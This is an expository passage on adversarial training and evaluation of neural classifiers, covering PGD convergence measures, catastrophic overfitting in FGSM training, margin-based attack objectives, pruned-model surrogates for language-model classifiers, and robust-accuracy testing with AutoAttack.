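In the original two-unit network at Euclidean radius 0.9, PGD moves straight down from (0, 1) and gets stuck at (0, 0.1). The gradient of the logistic loss at the start is (0, −0.090), so c = 0.9 × 0.090 = 0.081. Halfway down, at (0, 0.55), the gradient is (0, −0.0945) and c is 0.043. At (0, 0.1), c is zero, although the predicted label has not changed. Because c is also zero at the worst point in the disc, (0.570, 0.303), it does not distinguish a poor local maximum from the global one.

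The measure c also scales with the size of the gradient. When the network classifies an image very confidently, the ordinary loss has almost no gradient, so c is close to zero before the attack takes its first step.

Even so, the measure tracked attack strength in Wang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. They attacked an adversarially trained network with 10 steps of PGD and grouped the perturbed images by c. Groups with lower c had higher loss and lower accuracy. The measure also separated good training settings from bad ones better than the loss did, because the distribution of the loss was nearly the same in every setting.

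### When converged attacks help

Wang and colleagues found lower values of c at epoch 10 of 120 than at epochs 60 and 100. They took this as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early on. Small input gradients early in training could also produce low values, whatever the quality of the attack.

A direct test supports part of their interpretation. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs improved final robustness, and PGD also converged better later in training. Their full method stops attacking an image once c falls below a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and reaches zero by epoch 100. On an eight-layer network, this method achieved 42.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 40.0% for standard PGD training, and raised clean accuracy from 66.3% to 72.2%.

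Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the gain was only 0.9 points, from 36.3% to 37.3% after rounding. On a much larger network, the gain was 0.5 points, which could easily be within the variation between training runs. The experiments therefore give fairly good evidence that early attacks can be weak, and weaker evidence that a precise schedule improves robustness.

The method comes with a convergence theorem. If every attack reaches c ≤ δ, the average squared gradient of the robust training loss over T steps is at most a term that shrinks like 1/√T plus a term proportional to δ/μ. The theorem assumes that

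- the gradients of the loss are Lipschitz in the weights, and the weight gradient is also Lipschitz in the input,
- the loss is strongly concave in the input throughout the allowed set, at a rate of at least μ,
- random sampling of the training data adds only bounded variance to the weight gradient.

Strong concavity rules out the local maxima that make the inner loop hard, but it fails for every ReLU network trained with the logistic loss. Such a network is piecewise linear in its input, and the loss is convex in the network's output, so the loss is convex on each linear region and cannot be strongly concave there. Wang and colleagues justify the assumption by citing Sinha and colleagues, but the concavity in that work comes from a penalty on distance, which is absent when the attack is limited to a fixed radius. Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only a nearly stationary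 point of the robust loss, which may still have a high robust error.

### Sudden failure with a single step

Training with FGSM can work well for many epochs and then fail within one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that around epoch 23 of training on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The training attack had stopped producing harmful perturbations, so training no longer made the network robust to them.

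They traced the failure to a breakdown of the local linearity that FGSM relies on. They tracked this linearity by measuring the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random allowed point near it, which is 1 if the gradients are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 during the failure. Before the failure, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%.

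The same thing happened in a network with a single convolutional layer of four 3 × 3 filters, whose outputs pass through a ReLU and then directly to the final classification layer. At radius 10/255, this network failed around epoch 6.

One of the network's filters had turned into an edge detector. For example, a filter that multiplies the centre pixel by 8 and subtracts the eight pixels around it returns zero on a patch of uniform brightness, but a perturbation of size ν can change its result by 16ν. In the trained network, the filter's units were mostly off on clean images, and small random noise switched nearly half of them on. The gradient at the clean image was therefore a poor guide to the gradient nearby. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, the cosine between the two gradients rose from 0.08 to 0.71.

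Mianjy and Arora's proof also has to control switching units, and training had produced a filter that made many units switch at once. This problem did not exist at the start of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that a one-layer convolutional network with random weights has a cosine of at least 0.5 in the limit of many filters and patches.

Earlier work had recommended starting FGSM from a random point to prevent the failure. In their experiments, this raised the largest workable radius only from 6/255 to 9/255, and robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. They argue that the random start helps mainly by shortening the average perturbation. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for FGSM with a random start. Both runs used early stopping.

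Two-step PGD also failed at large enough radii, so a second step only raises the radius at which training fails. A penalty that keeps the two gradients aligned prevented the failure, but required about three times as much computation as FGSM training. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through The Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* reports that its fast method also reduces the failure. However, FGSM training did not fail on the larger ImageNet dataset at radii of 2/255 and 4/255.

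### A pruned model as the attacker

In language models, the inner loop takes so much computation that researchers now look for substitutes. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, train text classifiers built on language models by perturbing their internal activations, and eight steps of PGD take about two-thirds of the computation. They instead run PGD on a copy of the model with some neurons removed and apply the resulting perturbation to the full model. On film reviews, with a model of 1.4 billion parameters, removing 25% of the neurons cut computation per training step by about 20% but raised the success rate of a separate test attack on the full model from 26% to 33%. Removing 50% raised it to 89%, close to the 97% for a model with no defence. The choice of neurons mattered just as much as the number,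 since removing a random 25% gave a success rate of 95%.

### Attack objectives for several classes

With K classes, the network has an output f_k for each class and predicts the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities,

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))

and training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. With two classes, an attack can raise this loss only by moving the input towards a flip. With more, it can spread probability over several wrong classes without any of them overtaking the correct one.

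*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) gives a ten-class example in which an attack that maximizes cross-entropy loss selects a harmless perturbation over one that flips the label. The harmless perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, so the label does not change, but the loss is 2.21. The other perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51, which flips the label with a loss of only 0.71.

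Robey and colleagues also write that the loss can be arbitrarily large without a misclassification. For cross-entropy, that requires the number of classes to grow. With K classes, if the correct class has a probability below 1/K, another class must have a higher one, so a loss above log K, or 2.30 for ten classes, guarantees a misclassification. A loss below log 2, or 0.69, guarantees a correct prediction. Maximizing the loss can therefore select a correctly classified input over a misclassified one only when both losses lie between these two values.

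Their remedy is to give the attack a different objective. For every wrong class k, the attack maximises the margin f_k − f_y, then keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. A positive margin means the label has flipped. The outer loop still minimises the cross-entropy loss at the perturbed input. The attack and the outer loop no longer optimise the same function in opposite directions, which is why the game is called non-zero-sum. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument.

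Robey and colleagues prove that maximising these margins exactly finds a flip whenever one exists. The search can still fail, because each margin is a non-concave function of the input. With two classes, the margin has the same maxima as the logistic loss, so PGD still gets stuck in the two-unit example.

### Choosing which wrong class to attack

Mianjy and Arora extend the reflected loss to several classes by maximising the log-probability of the most likely wrong class. They acknowledge that this can fail even for a linear classifier. In their example, the input is (1, 0), the radius is 0.3, and the outputs at (p, q) are 2p, p and 10q. The first class is correct and the second is the most likely wrong one, but the second output stays below the first throughout the ball. The third output can exceed both, for example at (1, 0.3), where the outputs are 2, 1 and 3.

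Their attack moves away from this flip, because lowering q takes probability from the third class and so raises the second. The ordinary cross-entropy loss does better. Its gradient at the input is about (−0.42, 0.90), and one step of length 0.3 in that direction gives outputs of 1.74, 0.87 and 2.71, which flips the label.

Mianjy and Arora also report a case where the reflected loss did better than cross-entropy. They started from outputs of 3, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, and let the attack change the outputs directly. Each output could change by less than 0.51, and the Euclidean length of the whole change could be at most 0.7078. The shortest change that produces a tie has length 0.7071, so an attack that flips the predicted class must use almost all of the allowed length on the first two outputs. They evaluated a grid with 800 values for each output, sorted the attacks by loss,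 and found far more flips among the top 10, 100 and 1,000 under the reflected loss than under cross-entropy.

A direct calculation confirms that maximising cross-entropy does not flip the label. Its maximum is at a change of about (−0.51, 0.475, 0.123), where the first class still leads by 0.015 because the attack uses some of the allowed change to raise the third output. Maximising the log-probability of the second class also fails. Its maximum is at about (−0.481, 0.51, −0.096), where the first class leads by 0.009 because the attack uses some of the allowed change to lower the third output. The grid search therefore presumably used a different version of the reflected loss from the one defined for CIFAR-10. Maximising the margin between the first two outputs uses none of the allowed change on the third, and it does flip the label.

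These examples help explain why the choice of loss hardly mattered on CIFAR-10. When two classes hold nearly all the probability, the gradient of cross-entropy and the gradient of the rival class's log-probability point in almost the same direction. With sign steps, the two attacks then follow nearly the same path.

### Training on the margin

Robey and colleagues trained one residual network on CIFAR-10 with 10 steps of their margin attack and another with 10-step PGD on cross-entropy. They kept the final version of each network and the version that did best on held-out images. The table gives clean accuracy and the lowest accuracy under any of their five test attacks, both in per cent.

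| Training | Clean, best | Lowest under attack, best | Clean, final | Lowest under attack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | 83.7 | 43.6 | 83.2 | 39.5 |
| Margin attack | 85.4 | 44.3 | 85.3 | 44.1 |

The margin attack had little advantage for the best versions and a larger one at the end of training. PGD-trained networks often suffer from robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines as training continues. Robey and colleagues say that their method eliminates this decline, which they attribute to the use of cross-entropy in the attack.

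The two attacks differ in computation as well as in objective. With ten classes, the margin attack runs nine searches per image and keeps the best result, so it uses about nine times as many gradient steps as PGD on cross-entropy. A fairer test would give PGD the same amount of computation.

### Measuring robust accuracy

An attack can seem strong on one network and fail completely on another. In the same experiments, a network trained with FGSM had 75.4% accuracy on clean inputs and 94.2% under FGSM, so the attack corrected many of the network's mistakes. Under 40 steps of PGD, its accuracy was 1.6%. Testing a network only with the attack used in training can therefore greatly overstate its robustness.

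Random restarts make an attack less likely to end at a poor local maximum. If one random start leads to a flip with probability p, then R independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^R. In the two-unit example p is about 0.85, so two starts both miss the flip about 2% of the time. If p is 0.01, even ten starts all miss it about 90% of the time. Mianjy and Arora test on CIFAR-10 with 50 steps and 10 restarts, as do Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who train in half precision but test in single precision because coarse rounding of the gradients can make a network look too robust.

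A scale-invariant loss protects against vanishing gradients. Suppose the outputs are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct. Multiplying them all by 10 changes no prediction, but it shrinks the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the correct class's output from 0.13 to about 0.000000002 in size. A scale-invariant loss can instead divide the second output minus the first, which is −2, by the gap between the largest and third-largest outputs, which is 4. The result is −0.5 both before and after the multiplication, so rescaling the outputs can no longer weaken the attack.

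Attack ensembles combine methods with different weaknesses. AutoAttack, the set of attacks that Croce and Hein ran on published defences, has four parts:

- PGD on cross-entropy, with automatic adjustment of the step size,
- a version that targets particular wrong classes,
- FAB, which looks for the nearest misclassified point,
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack for its rankings.

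On classifiers that are already well trained, a good targeted attack changes nearly as many predictions as the AutoAttack ensemble. Robey and colleagues compared the two on nine leading RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, published between 2021 and 2023. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 63.4% to 70.7% at radius 8/255. Their margin attack, with 30 steps and no restarts, came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's result on every model, and AutoAttack's own targeted part came within 0.15 points with 30 steps. Ensembles are most useful against defences that hide or distort their gradients, so these models do not show their full value.

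No single attack is reliably the strongest, even among the standard ones. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, the final PGD-trained network had an accuracy of 42.6% under PGD with automatic step sizes and 39.5% under ordinary PGD with 40 steps. Counting an image as robust only when every available attack fails on it gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than either attack alone.
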